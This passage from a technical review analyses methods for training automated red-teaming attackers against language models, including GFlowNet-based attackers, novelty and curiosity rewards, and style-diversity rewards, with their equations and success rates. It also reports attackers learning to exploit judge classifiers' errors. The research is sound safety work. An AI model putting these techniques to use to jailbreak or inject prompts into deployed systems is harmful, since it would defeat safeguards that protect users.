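REINFORCE had the highest success rate, but its prompts were nearly identical. Flow training alone succeeded 12% of the time, less often than an untrained GPT-2 shown five example attacks, which succeeded 18% or 27% of the time (two tables in the paper disagree). Adding the second stage raised the rate to 85%, which suggests that the flow-trained attacker had found many good attacks during training but did not write them often at the end, and that the second stage recovered them. Lee and colleagues also report benefits for attacking other models and for safety tuning.

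They tested how sensitive the second stage is to $\beta$ by varying it from 0.01 to 1. Flow training alone tended to produce attacks with either high success and little variety or high variety and little success. After retraining, the attacker kept a good balance between success and variety across the range.

Whether the first stage has to be a GFlowNet is less clear. On Llama-2-7b-chat, flow training collected 9,021 prompts that passed the thresholds, and the retrained attacker succeeded 63% of the time with a mean embedding distance of 0.68. When Lee and colleagues tried to collect prompts with the novelty-trained attacker instead, they got none, so they had nothing to retrain on. These results show that the second stage needs successful attacks to train on, but not that flow training would beat another method that could also supply thousands of them.

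The attacker also reproduces the judge's mistakes, since it samples in proportion to the judge's scores. When Lee and colleagues used a hate-speech classifier as the judge for Llama-2, the attacker learned to write prompts that the target refused but the classifier scored as successes. The classifier scored one refusal 0.96, while Llama Guard, a classifier built to detect unsafe conversations, scored it 0.02. The team therefore used Llama Guard as the judge for all the safety-tuned targets. But they also used it to measure the final success rates, so prompts that exploited its errors would be counted as successes.

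The method still raises success rates with newer models. In *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026) applied both stages to an attacker based on Qwen3-1.7b, with Gemma3-4b as the target. The success rate rose from 8% after initial training to 79% after both stages. The mean similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, which they still consider high. They did not report results for the flow stage separately, so it is unclear how much each stage contributed to the gain.

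Both papers measured variety by the average embedding distance or similarity between all the prompts. Lee and colleagues' attacker also chose what to request, and Song and colleagues showed that differences in the request account for much of such distances. The example attacks in Lee and colleagues' paper are mostly direct, one-sentence requests about different kinds of harm. They do not disguise the request with role-play or similar tricks, and the paper leaves jailbreaks built around a given request to future work. The results are therefore good evidence that flow training followed by maximum likelihood can vary what an attacker asks for, but weak evidence that it finds different attack styles.

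## Why do flow-trained attackers still collapse, and what has reduced it?

Sampling in proportion to reward prevents collapse only if the attacker learns the right distribution, and in practice it often doesn't. Training requires estimating the sum of all rewards, which is hard to learn, and it relies on judge scores that are noisy and too high for gibberish. Stable-GFlowNet (2026) addresses all three problems and found about seven times as many unique attacks as an earlier flow-trained attacker. Active Attacks safety-tunes the target model between rounds so that attacks already found stop earning reward.

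### A poor estimate of Z

Trajectory balance compares each prompt's probability with its reward divided by $Z_\theta$, the learned estimate of the sum of all rewards. An error in $Z_\theta$ skews the comparison the same way for every prompt. If the estimate is too low, every prompt in the batch seems too rare, and training makes them all more likely. If it is too high, training makes the whole batch less likely and moves probability to other text, most of it gibberish.

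These extra pushes cancel out across a very large sample of newly written prompts, but not in a small batch or for prompts replayed from a buffer. An estimate that is too low can therefore reinforce whatever prompts the attacker happens to train on, good or bad.

The estimate is hard to learn because the attacker sees only a tiny fraction of the prompts that contribute to the sum. Kwon and colleagues give the example of a molecule-design task with $10^{10}$ possible sequences. Trajectory balance failed to converge when the learned value started at 0 and began to converge only when it started at 10. A tester would not know a good starting value in advance.

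Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GFlowRL*, tested whether a learned estimate of $Z$ helps in FlowRL, a flow-based method for training reasoning models in which a small network estimates a separate $Z$ for each problem. Replacing the network's output with random numbers left average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks almost unchanged, at 36.2% compared with 35.6%. The network also made training unstable. The size of the gradient exceeded one million in 55 of 421 updates, whereas under GRPO it never exceeded 6.2.

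Their explanation is that the language model starts out well trained, but the network has to learn $Z$ from scratch in a few hundred updates. This is only indirect evidence about an attacker that learns $Z$ as a single number instead of training a network to predict it. However, FlowRL also failed to converge when they used it to train an attacker, a task in which rewards are noisier and successes rarer than in mathematics.

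### Noisy rewards and high scores for gibberish

A prompt's measured reward varies because the target samples its answers at random and the judge makes mistakes. Suppose two prompts should both score 0.8 but receive 0.9 and 0.7. An attacker that samples in proportion to these scores would learn to write the first prompt 1.3 times as often as the second. The reward that Lee and colleagues used raises the score to the tenth power, which increases the factor to about 12. Their replay buffer can also preserve such an error, because it stores each prompt with the score it first received.

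Gibberish causes a different problem. Kwon and colleagues report that judges may give it scores of about 0.2 to 0.3, although it should score close to zero. This matters less for an attacker that maximises reward, since a successful attack scores higher. But an attacker that samples in proportion to reward would write an attack with a perfect score only four times as often as any one gibberish string with a score of 0.25. Since gibberish strings vastly outnumber readable prompts, the target distribution consists mostly of gibberish, so learning it more accurately would not help.

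The judge is wrong when it gives random text a moderate score, although some unreadable strings do work as attacks. The usual remedy is to multiply the reward by the prompt's probability under a reference model, but this also keeps the attacker close to text that is already likely under that model.

### Comparing prompts in pairs

Stable-GFlowNet removes the learned estimate by comparing two prompts at a time. Suppose prompts A and B have rewards of 0.9 and 0.6. Trajectory balance has zero loss on both when

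$$\log Z+\log p_\theta(A)-\log 0.9=0,\qquad \log Z+\log p_\theta(B)-\log 0.6=0.$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels $\log Z$ and leaves

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(A)}{p_\theta(B)}=\log\frac{0.9}{0.6}.$$

The attacker should write A 1.5 times as often as B, whatever the rewards of all other prompts add up to. Kwon and colleagues turn this condition into a loss, which they call contrastive trajectory balance:

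$$\mathcal{L}(x_1,x_2)=\left(\log\frac{p_\theta(x_1)}{p_\theta(x_2)}-\log\frac{R(x_1)}{R(x_2)}\right)^2.$$

If the attacker writes A 20% of the time and B 5%, the loss is $(\ln 4-\ln 1.5)^2$, or about 0.96, and training makes A less likely and B more likely. If the attacker writes A 15% of the time and B 10%, the loss is zero.

The proof that this loss has the right solution is short. Let $f(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log R(x)$, so that the loss on a pair is $(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2$. For two prompts drawn independently from the attacker, the average squared difference is twice the variance:

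$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x_1)-f(x_2))^2\big]=2\,\mathrm{Var}(f).$$

The variance of $f$ is zero only if $f$ equals a constant $C$ for every prompt the attacker can write. In that case $p_\theta(x)=e^C R(x)$. Probabilities sum to 1, so $e^C$ must equal $1/Z$, and the attacker samples exactly in proportion to reward. The proof assumes that every reward is positive and that the attacker gives every prompt nonzero probability, as language models do.

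This result protects against collapse less than it may seem to, because an almost completely collapsed attacker also has a loss close to zero. Suppose two prompts are equally good. The average loss is 0.87 if the attacker writes one of them once in 10 attempts, 0.10 if once in 1,000, and 0.0004 if once in a million.

Stable-GFlowNet therefore still needs a replay buffer. Each batch of 12 contains eight new prompts and four from the buffer, which holds only fairly high-scoring prompts that differ enough from one another in embedding space. Comparing all the pairs in a batch takes almost no extra compute because none of the models has to generate more text. A run of 400 updates took about 0.3 hours with either loss.

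### Ignoring pairs with similar rewards

A comparison between two prompts contains the noise from both rewards, so if the errors in the log rewards are independent and have equal variance, their difference has twice that variance. Kwon and colleagues therefore skip any pair whose log rewards differ by no more than a threshold $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.5$, training uses a pair only if one reward is more than 1.65 times the other. It would skip the two equally good prompts that happened to score 0.9 and 0.7, but still compare either with a prompt that scored 0.3.

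Training can skip a pair of prompts and still determine their relative frequency. If the prompt scoring 0.9 must be three times as common as the one scoring 0.3, and the prompt scoring 0.7 must be 2.33 times as common as the one scoring 0.3, the ratio between the 0.9 and 0.7 prompts follows. In general, zero loss still means sampling in proportion to reward as long as the compared pairs connect all the prompts, directly or through other prompts. But if the prompts split into two groups with no compared pair linking them, the attacker could write prompts from one group a thousand times as often as prompts from the other without any penalty.

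Kwon and colleagues use a result about random graphs to argue that the prompts will usually be connected. That result assumes the lines appear independently, but here they depend on the rewards. A simpler argument shows that the prompts are connected if the highest and lowest log rewards differ by more than $2\sigma$. Every other prompt's log reward then differs by more than $\sigma$ from at least one of those two extremes, and the extremes also differ from each other by more than $\sigma$. At $\sigma=0.5$, the best prompt's reward has to be more than about 2.7 times the worst's, which is easy to satisfy when some attacks fail.

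The experiment on a small grid fits this condition. Without noise, the log rewards spanned about 5.7, so thresholds up to about 2.8 should be safe. Training converged well at thresholds of 0, 1 and 2, became slow and unstable at 3, and failed above 3. In the jailbreak experiments, a threshold of 7 broke the connections within batches. The success rate stayed about the same, but the number of unique attacks fell sharply.

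### A floor on fluency

Stable-GFlowNet also replaces the reference-model multiplier with a threshold. It averages the log-probabilities of the $k$ tokens in a prompt that are least likely under the reference model. If the average is below the threshold, the reward drops to practically zero. Otherwise the reward stays the same, so making the text even more ordinary doesn't increase it.

Kwon and colleagues average the log-probabilities of the seven least likely tokens and find that a threshold of around −10 balances success and variety. If a prompt contains one rare name at −14 and its next six least likely tokens are each at −5, the average is −6.3 and the prompt passes. It would fail if the test used only the least likely token. A string with seven tokens at −14 would fail either way.

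A threshold on the whole prompt's log-probability is less reliable because it depends on length. With a cutoff of −100, a fluent 40-token prompt averaging −3 per token would fail at −120, while 12 tokens of gibberish averaging −8 would pass at −96. In the experiments, this kind of cutoff led to shorter prompts, and the results were more sensitive to its exact value.

### The test on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct

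The main experiment used the small open model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as the target and Llama Guard 3 as the judge. Kwon and colleagues had each attacker write 1,024 prompts and counted a prompt as successful if its average score over five answers exceeded 0.5. The averages over three such trials were:

| Attacker | Unique attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, a standard policy-gradient method | 3 | 92% |
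| PPO with rewards for novelty | 4 | 37% |
| Earlier flow method | 18 | 94% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 75 | 7% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 134 | 93% |

The earlier flow method succeeded as often as Stable-GFlowNet but collapsed almost as badly as PPO. Its successes, about 960 in total, fell into only 18 clusters, or one for every 54 successes. Its Self-BLEU was 0.98, so its prompts were worded almost identically. Stable-GFlowNet had one cluster for every seven successes and a Self-BLEU of 0.64. When a different judge, ShieldGemma, scored the attacks, Stable-GFlowNet still had 107 unique attacks to the earlier method's 15, so its advantage does not depend on errors peculiar to the training judge.

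The comparison with Jailbreak-R1 is less clear. It had about 75 successes, a 7% success rate, and nearly every one was distinct. The count of unique attacks depends on success rate as well as variety, because an attacker cannot have more unique attacks than successes. If Jailbreak-R1's successes continued to be distinct, it would need about 1,800 prompts to find 134 unique attacks. In a comparison of 75 successes from each attacker, Stable-GFlowNet could at best tie.

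Jailbreak-R1 was also at a disadvantage on this target. Its developers trained the larger, 8-billion-parameter model against eight other models, and Kwon and colleagues used the published version because retraining it would have cost too much. The table therefore shows that Stable-GFlowNet found more distinct working attacks for a fixed number of prompts, but not that its training method produces more variety than Jailbreak-R1's.

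The count of 134 clusters may also overstate the range of ideas. All six sample attacks that Kwon and colleagues print for Stable-GFlowNet ask for a catchy slogan, name or title for a disreputable business or scheme. Six examples are too few to represent about 950 successful attacks, but they suggest that different clusters can share a template.

### How much each change contributed

Kwon and colleagues trained attackers with each combination of loss and reward and counted the unique attacks:

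| Reward | Trajectory balance | Pairwise loss |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's score alone | 0 | 0 |
| Score times reference-model probability | 14 | 20 |
| Score with a cutoff on total log-probability | 65 | 78 |
| Score with a floor on the least likely tokens | 67 | 108 |

Skipping pairs with similar rewards raised the last figure from 108 to 121 and the success rate from 83% to 92%.

Changing the reward made the largest difference. Replacing the reference-model multiplier with the fluency floor, while keeping trajectory balance, raised the number of unique attacks from 14 to 67. Removing the learned $Z$ while keeping the multiplier added only six. The reference model was therefore a major cause of the narrowing, and better training on the same target distribution could not have helped much.

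The pairwise form itself seems to matter little. Kwon and colleagues also tried replacing $\log Z_\theta$ with an estimate from the batch, which amounts to comparing each prompt's $f$ with the batch's mean or median:

| Loss, all with the fluency floor | Unique attacks | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory balance | 67 | 86% |
| Batch mean | 106 | 91% |
| Batch median | 110 | 87% |
| Pairwise | 108 | 83% |
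| Pairwise, skipping similar rewards | 121 | 92% |

When every pair is used, the pairwise loss is the same as the batch-mean loss up to a constant factor, so the eight-point gap between their success rates is probably mostly variation between runs. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler losses do about as well, but argue that using pairs lets training skip the uninformative ones. Skipping them gained only 13 unique attacks, about one standard deviation (12.8) for Stable-GFlowNet across the three trials of the main experiment. The evidence for the fluency floor and for removing the learned $Z$ is much stronger.

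Bartoldson and colleagues had already replaced the learned $Z$ with a batch mean in 2025, in the system whose faster search did not reliably make attacks more varied. Liu and colleagues use a similar batch estimate and limit how strongly unusual examples can affect an update. On mathematics problems, removing one of these limits lowered accuracy from 40.9% to 37.0%, and a loss based on variance alone barely improved on the starting model.

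Their full method trained a stable attacker where FlowRL had failed. Its average success rate on AdvBench across three target models was 82.5%, compared with 80.1% for the strongest earlier attacker they tested. The experiment shows that a batch estimate can stabilise an attacker's training, but not that it widens the range of attacks, because they measured variety only in mathematical solutions.

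### Changing the target between rounds

Even a perfectly trained attacker favours weaknesses with many working prompts, because it samples prompts in proportion to their reward. Suppose the rewards of all prompts about one kind of harm add up to 900 and those for another kind add up to 10. The attacker would write about the second kind only about 1% of the time. If the developer then trained the target to resist the first kind, so that its total fell to 9, the second kind's share would rise to 53%.

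Active Attacks, from Yun and colleagues, uses this effect. In each round, the attacker trains for 1,000 updates with trajectory balance, and the target is then safety-tuned on all the successful prompts collected so far, each paired with a refusal. The attacker starts the next round from its initial state with an empty replay buffer, so that it does not keep repeating old attacks. After five rounds, a final attacker learns by maximum likelihood from the prompts collected in every round, which are kept in a separate store, so the final set of attacks still covers weaknesses that were fixed along the way.

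Yun and colleagues found that the earlier two-stage flow method could settle on one type of harm even when its embedding distance was fairly high. Against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, all their examples of its attacks asked how to find someone's home or current location. They therefore introduced *categorical distance*, the chance that two randomly chosen prompts belong to different harm categories, counting prompts judged harmless as one category. Active Attacks scored higher on this measure than the other methods they tested, and its attacks on the same model covered 6 of the judge's 11 harm categories. Variety increased over the first five rounds, then levelled off.

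These are categories of harm, not attack styles, so the gain is mainly in what the attacker requests. At least part of the gain also comes from the judge. The paper's example for one of the six categories is an ordinary question about how doctors treat tetanus, which a defender would not want a model to refuse. With another judge, the mean embedding distance rose only from 0.47 to 0.53.

Yun and colleagues also tested each method's attacks on a copy of the target trained to refuse the other method's attacks. Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against the copy trained on the earlier flow method's prompts, while the earlier method succeeded only 0.07% of the time in the reverse test. Yun and colleagues call this an improvement of more than 400 times, but the ratio compares attacks on two differently trained models, and its tiny denominator inflates it. The 31.28% figure also varied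 greatly between the three runs, with a standard deviation of about 26 points. The gap was still large when averaged over four target models, at 28% versus 0.2%.

The wider search reduced average success against the original targets from 97% for the earlier flow method to 89%. It added only 1 hour 18 minutes to about 22.5 hours of training. Changing the target also improved attackers trained with REINFORCE and with novelty rewards, so the benefit is not specific to flow training. The comparisons combine safety tuning of the target with resetting the attacker, so they don't show how much each contributed.

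Active Attacks changes the rewards between rounds and Stable-GFlowNet changes how the attacker learns from them, so the two could be used together. Kwon and colleagues did not include Active Attacks in their comparison.

### A small test in English and Turkish

Ozcam and colleagues tested the earlier two-stage flow method in Turkish as well as English. They first tried to make the attacker's initial training data more varied. They removed near-duplicates from the prompts Lee and colleagues had used, leaving 2,500, and added 600 of their own. This improved results in both languages, but even the English prompts still had the high mean similarity of 0.54 mentioned earlier.

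The Turkish attacks were more alike than the English ones, although they succeeded more often against Gemma3-4b, the model used in training. Against the larger Gemma3-12b, the English attacks kept their high success rate, while the Turkish ones succeeded much less often. Ozcam and colleagues attribute this drop to the Turkish attacks' lack of variety. That is plausible, but the larger model may also have better safety training in Turkish, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

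They argue that high harmfulness scores make up for the attacks' similarity. That is doubtful for a defender, because similar attacks can score highly while leaving most of the target's weaknesses untested.

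## Does rewarding novelty produce new kinds of attack?

A novelty reward gives the attacker a higher score for a prompt unlike those it has already written. In experiments, it reliably makes the wording of successful attacks more varied. The evidence that it produces new attack styles is weaker, and the strongest comes from a method that rewards rare styles directly. The reward also needs careful weighting, because the attacker can get it for prompts that fail.

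### A reward with a memory

Entropy depends only on the attacker's current policy. An attacker that chooses evenly among ten working prompts has an entropy of about 3.3 bits, and it earns the same entropy bonus after 100,000 attempts as after ten. A novelty reward also depends on what the attacker has done before. Once all ten prompts are in its history, repeating any of them earns little novelty reward, so an eleventh prompt that works equally well earns more in total.

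Hong and colleagues took this idea from *curiosity-driven exploration*, a kind of reinforcement learning in which a program earns reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Leaving out the attacker's own instructions, as before, their objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\Big[R(y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\lambda_B B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}(x)+\lambda_C B_{\cos}(x)\Big].$$

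The first two terms are the judge's score and the KL penalty, and the third is an entropy bonus. The last two, $B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}$ and $B_{\cos}$, reward novelty. $B_{\mathrm{BLEU}}$ is minus the prompt's Self-BLEU score against every prompt written so far in training, and $B_{\cos}$ is minus its average cosine similarity to them. Both are near zero for an unfamiliar prompt and lower the more the prompt resembles earlier ones.

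The two novelty terms had a weight of 1, the same as the judge's score, while the entropy bonus had a weight of 0.01 and the KL penalty 0.001. Because such a small KL penalty did little to keep the attacker's prompts close to ordinary language, Hong and colleagues added a penalty from a gibberish detector when they tested instruction-following models.

An attacker rewarded for novelty keeps changing its prompts, because each success lowers the reward for similar ones. Its most useful product may therefore be the full set of prompts it wrote during training. Hong and colleagues measure success and variety over that set, not over new samples from the finished attacker.

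### What the novelty terms added

Hong and colleagues tested each term on a small task. The attacker, a 137-million-parameter version of GPT-2, received the first four words of a film review and added up to ten tokens. The target, another GPT-2, continued the text, and a classifier scored the continuation for toxicity.

The entropy bonus alone slightly raised success and embedding distance but did not improve Self-BLEU. The novelty terms increased variety more. Rewarding low Self-BLEU improved both measures of variety, and combining all three terms gave the most variety with about the same success. A stronger KL penalty, one of the usual alternatives, increased variety but lowered success. The other, raising the attacker's sampling temperature from 0.7 to 2.0, also failed to match the novelty terms.

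Part of this result is circular because the attacker was trained on nearly the same quantities used to measure its variety. The effect of the Self-BLEU reward on embedding distance is more convincing because the reward did not include that distance. The comparison may also understate entropy's effect, since its weight was a hundredth of the novelty terms', but raising the entropy weight to 1 considerably reduced success. Ten tokens can hardly convey an attack style, so the test measures variety in wording.

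The attacker repeated itself far less against larger targets. It found about 50,000 different prompts that drew answers with a toxicity score above 0.9 from GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct. Four runs without the novelty terms and the entropy bonus found 11, 39, 69 and 8,395. Any two prompts that were not identical counted as different, so these figures are not comparable with other researchers' counts of clusters.

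The nine prompts printed for the target Dolly-v2-7B are mostly short, undisguised requests about sex. The attacker's one trick against Dolly was to leave some sentences unfinished. Dolly tended to complete them, despite its training to follow instructions.

### 196 flagged prompts, or none

Hong and colleagues then attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, a safety-trained model. Its developers had reported that it gave no toxic answers to a standard set of prompts. The curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose answers the toxicity classifier flagged. If this run made 40,000 attempts, as the others on instruction-following models did, that was about 0.5% of them.

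The published examples suggest that many of the 196 were classifier errors. In one, the attacker asks how to tell whether a cat is a good friend. The target replies that cats cannot be friends with humans, and the classifier gives this reply a 99% probability of being toxic. In another, the attacker asks how many dogs can be in a litter, and the target says that the question makes no sense. Nearly all of the 14 examples pair a harmless or garbled question with a mistaken but harmless objection. The target had standing instructions to explain when a question made no sense, so these replies were mostly poor attempts to follow them.

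A few answers would be insulting if anyone meant them, such as the claim that a Chinese cook has no personal life. The classifier was trained on a dataset of implied hate speech about groups of people. It may have reacted to sentences that describe a group as "not capable" of something, including sentences about cats.

Sixteen people also tried to provoke the same model, using 100 prompts in total, and none of the answers scored above 0.5. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated testing is effective. But the people were presumably trying to get toxic answers, while the attacker was trained to raise the score, so the comparison may show only that the attacker was better at finding the classifier's errors.

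Lee and colleagues ran the same method against the same model and found no successful attacks. None of the 10,000 prompts they sampled from the trained attacker scored above 0.2.

The most important difference is probably the judge. Lee and colleagues used Llama Guard after seeing a hate-speech classifier flag refusals from this target. A judge that wrongly flagged fewer refusals would remove most of the 196. It would also make training harder, because false alarms give an attacker something to learn from. If every prompt scores close to zero, almost all the guidance comes from the novelty and entropy terms.

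The papers also counted prompts differently, since Hong and colleagues included every prompt from training. This cannot explain the whole gap, because Lee and colleagues also found nothing usable in their own training record. Other training settings may also have differed. Rescoring the 196 prompts with Llama Guard would help settle the question, but neither paper reports such a test.

### Comparing a prompt with its nearest neighbours

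Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DiveR-CT*, identify a flaw in the curiosity method. The method averages a prompt's similarity over the entire prompt history, so each new prompt matters less as the history grows.

Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts, and an unusual prompt has an average similarity of 0.10 to them. If the attacker writes it 100 more times, that average rises only to about 0.11, so the attacker can keep earning the reward with prompts like this one. The Self-BLEU term would penalize exact copies but not rewordings.

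DiveR-CT compares each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history. Once the history contains 16 copies of a prompt, another copy has an average similarity of 1 to those neighbours and receives the lowest semantic reward. Plots of the embeddings fit this explanation, with the curiosity attacker's prompts drifting mainly in one direction and DiveR-CT's spreading more evenly.

### Harmfulness as a threshold

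DiveR-CT also changes the role of the judge. Zhao and colleagues argue that a defender has little reason to prefer an answer that scores 0.96 to one that scores 0.83, especially when the judge is imperfect. Pushing every score towards the maximum narrows the search for no benefit. Their attacker instead maximises novelty, along with the usual entropy and KL terms, on condition that the average harm score reaches a threshold $\tau$:

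$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[\text{novelty and other terms}]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[s]\ge\tau.$$

Here $s$ is the judge's score. A second constraint limits gibberish. During training, the weight on harm rises while the average score is below the threshold and falls once the score is above it. The curiosity method keeps that weight fixed.

Zhao and colleagues compared the methods using the same small instruction-tuned GPT-2 as attacker and target, with about 512,000 prompts per run and three runs per setting. They adjusted the curiosity method's weight on harm so that the success rates roughly matched:

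| Attacker | Success rate | 1 minus Self-BLEU | Mean embedding distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and KL penalty only | 89% | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 1 | 87% | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.9 | 87% | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.4 | 69% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.7 | 69% | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| Curiosity, harm weight 0.3 | 44% | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| DiveR-CT, threshold 0.5 | 49% | 0.84 | 0.40 |

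Both novelty methods produce far more varied attacks than the attacker without novelty rewards. DiveR-CT's attacks are more varied than the curiosity method's at every level of success, but the gain in embedding distance is small.

The nearest-neighbour reward probably accounts for much of the difference between the last two rows, where the mean distances are 0.36 and 0.40. When Zhao and colleagues added that reward to the curiosity method, its mean distance was 0.39 at a success rate of 48%. This attribution is rough because the differences are close to the variation between runs.

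The success rates also suggest that an attacker with a threshold of 0.5 fails about half the time, rather than collecting moderately harmful answers as the threshold's rationale implies. The constraint applies to the average score, not to each prompt, and the share of prompts that succeed almost equals the threshold, as would be expected if most answers score close to 0 or 1. Testers can still discard the failures, and the main practical benefit is that they can choose the success rate in advance.

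DiveR-CT's prompts often used recognisable framings that were absent from the other attackers' examples, asking for harmful content as jokes, satire or sarcasm. With Llama Guard 2 as the judge, it also found requests about cybersecurity that the other methods missed, although these are a new type of harm rather than a new style of attack. The small GPT-2 target had no refusal training, so the humorous framings are weak evidence about what works on an aligned model.

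### Rewarding a change of tactic

Beutel and colleagues give the attacker its goals instead of letting it choose them. Before training, a language model writes many goals or turns prompts from an existing dataset into goals. Each goal comes with a yes-or-no question that a judge uses to check whether the target did what the goal describes. The attacker then learns to reach whichever goal it receives.

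It makes a series of attempts at each goal, five in training and ten in testing, and sees which of its earlier attempts worked. From the second attempt on, it earns a reward for being different:

$$R_{\mathrm{div}}=1-\max_{t<T}\,\mathrm{sim}\big(\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(x_t),\,\phi_{\mathrm{style}}(x_T)\big).$$

A new attempt $x_T$ scores poorly if it resembles even one earlier attempt $x_t$ in the series. Here $\phi_{\mathrm{style}}$ is the prompt's embedding after removing the directions that the goals occupy, so changing the topic raises the score little. The attacker's memory covers only the current series, so the attacker can reuse a tactic on the next goal.

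For jailbreaks, the target was GPT-4 Turbo and a general moderation classifier decided whether an attack had succeeded. The results are averages over three training runs, except for the untrained attacker. Style diversity is the embedding distance that remains after removing the goal directions:

| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 1% | 0.67 |
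| Trained on success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity | 69% | 0.21 |
| Varied goals, no reward for difference | 89% | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, reward for any difference | 86% | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, reward for difference in style | 79% | 0.48 |

Attacks generated with the style reward were more than twice as diverse in style as those from the curiosity method. The curiosity method's success rate also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 42 percentage points, and a human reader would find its attacks fairly uniform. It may have been at a disadvantage, since Beutel and colleagues' version kept only the last ten batches of prompts in memory.

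The varied goals were less effective than the table suggests. The reward averaged the answer to the yes-or-no question with the moderation classifier's score, and the attackers mostly learned to raise the classifier's score. Judged by the yes-or-no questions, the attacker without a diversity reward reached its assigned goal 15% of the time, and the attackers with one did so only 3% of the time. Most successes therefore drew a harmful answer other than the one the goal called for.

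On prompt injection, the yes-or-no question alone determined success, so the attacker could not ignore its goal. The full method succeeded 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62. Without the reward for difference, the figures were 32% and 0.56, a gap well within the variation between runs. In several of the printed examples, the last attempt makes much the same request as the first, with a chattier tone or a new sign-off. A distance measure that leaves out the goal can evidently reward a change in tone as if it were a new tactic.

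### Rewarding rare styles

Song and colleagues combine the rare-style reward described earlier with two rewards for differences in content. One compares an attack with the most similar effective attack in its group, and the other compares it with its nearest neighbours in a store of earlier attacks. They remove information about the request from the embeddings before measuring either difference.

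Only the last comparison takes earlier attempts into account. The reward for a rare style depends only on the current group, so it rises again whenever the attacker uses that style less. This suits a tester, who would not want the attacker to abandon a working style permanently.

The most informative comparison is with SEMA, an attacker trained with the same kind of success reward and no reward for variety. Each attacker had ten attempts per request:

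| Target and list of requests | SEMA | With variety rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (training target), AdvBench | 97% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, AdvBench | 24% | 71% |
| GPT-5-mini, AdvBench | 27% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, HarmBench | 25% | 53% |
| GPT-5-mini, HarmBench | 23% | 35% |

The variety rewards hardly changed success against the training target, but they raised it considerably in three of the four tests on targets not used in training. HarmBench is a fairer test than AdvBench because most of the AdvBench requests were also in the training data.

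SEMA was also the strongest competitor in the earlier count of styles, which compared attackers at the same number of successes. SEMA and the attacker rewarded for difference share a success reward and a training target, so that count is the best evidence that rewarding difference can widen the range of styles. The count used a different list of styles from the one in training, so the attacker was not simply learning to match its training labels. However, its reward still depends on a fixed list and cannot detect a style that nobody has named.

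It is less clear which of the rewards deserves the credit. Song and colleagues removed them in turn in a test with 30 requests and five attempts at each:

| Training reward | First-attempt success | Mean distance within a request |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 67% | 0.26 |
| Without the rare-style reward | 57% | 0.24 |
| Without the content rewards | 60% | 0.18 |
| Without removing request information | 71% | 0.22 |

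The content rewards, which directly reward embedding distance, raised it the most. The test did not count styles, so it does not measure how much the rare-style reward contributed to the larger number found. With only 150 attempts per row, some of the differences in success may be due to chance.

### How much weight to give novelty

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding a reward for variety can have unpredictable effects. The attacker, Qwen3-8B, receives a written goal, a specific example of it and a suggested way to disguise the request. Training on 15 goals raised its average success rate on those goals from 34% to 85%. Its success rate on other goals rose from 21% to 29%.

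Training did not by itself make the attacks more varied. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more diverse than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, the more successful ones also tended to produce more diverse attacks.

Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for attacks that differed from a fixed set written by the untrained model. This reward ignores attacks generated during training, so an attacker that has moved away from the fixed set can repeat itself without losing reward. In one setup, the added reward slightly lowered success on the training goals, raised it on unfamiliar goals, and made successful attacks more diverse than the untrained model's. In another setup, with a different target and longer training, the attacker collapsed and almost none of its attacks worked. Each result comes from a single run with equal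 weights on success and diversity, so the cause of the collapse is unknown. When the researchers read the attacks, they could not identify any new features that the added reward had produced.

When the reward adds novelty to success, a novel prompt that fails can score higher than a familiar one that works. With the curiosity method's weights, a working prompt with a Self-BLEU of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.6 scores 1 − 0.9 − 0.6 = −0.5. A failed prompt with values of 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. A working prompt with those same values would score 0.7, but the attacker may never find one if the target refuses nearly everything.

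Later methods guard against this. DiveR-CT raises the weight on harm when the average harm score is too low. Beutel and colleagues multiply the rewards for success and difference, so an attack that fails completely gets no reward, however unusual it is. Song and colleagues reward variety only when the attack is effective.

These safeguards reduce the need for tuning but do not remove it. When Song and colleagues roughly doubled the usual weights on variety, the share of requests with at least one success in five attempts fell from 93% to 73%, even though failed attacks earned no variety reward. The curiosity method is even more sensitive to its weights. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, lowering its weight on harm from 0.4 to 0.3 cut success from 69% to 44%. Success also fell sharply against Llama-2-7b-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a weight that had worked on the small GPT-2 target.

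In the most extreme case, Lee and colleagues trained a novelty-rewarded attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat for more than four days. Its prompts had a mean embedding distance of 0.85, well above that of the two-stage flow attacker, but none of them worked.

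## Can the attack styles be listed in advance and searched one by one?

A tester can lay out attack styles and types of harm as a grid, then search for the best attack in each cell. This approach is called quality-diversity search, and its most thorough version fills almost the whole grid. But even a full grid contains only the styles someone listed, and different cells can still hold nearly identical prompts. The results also seem to depend on the language model that writes the prompts.

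### One best attack per cell

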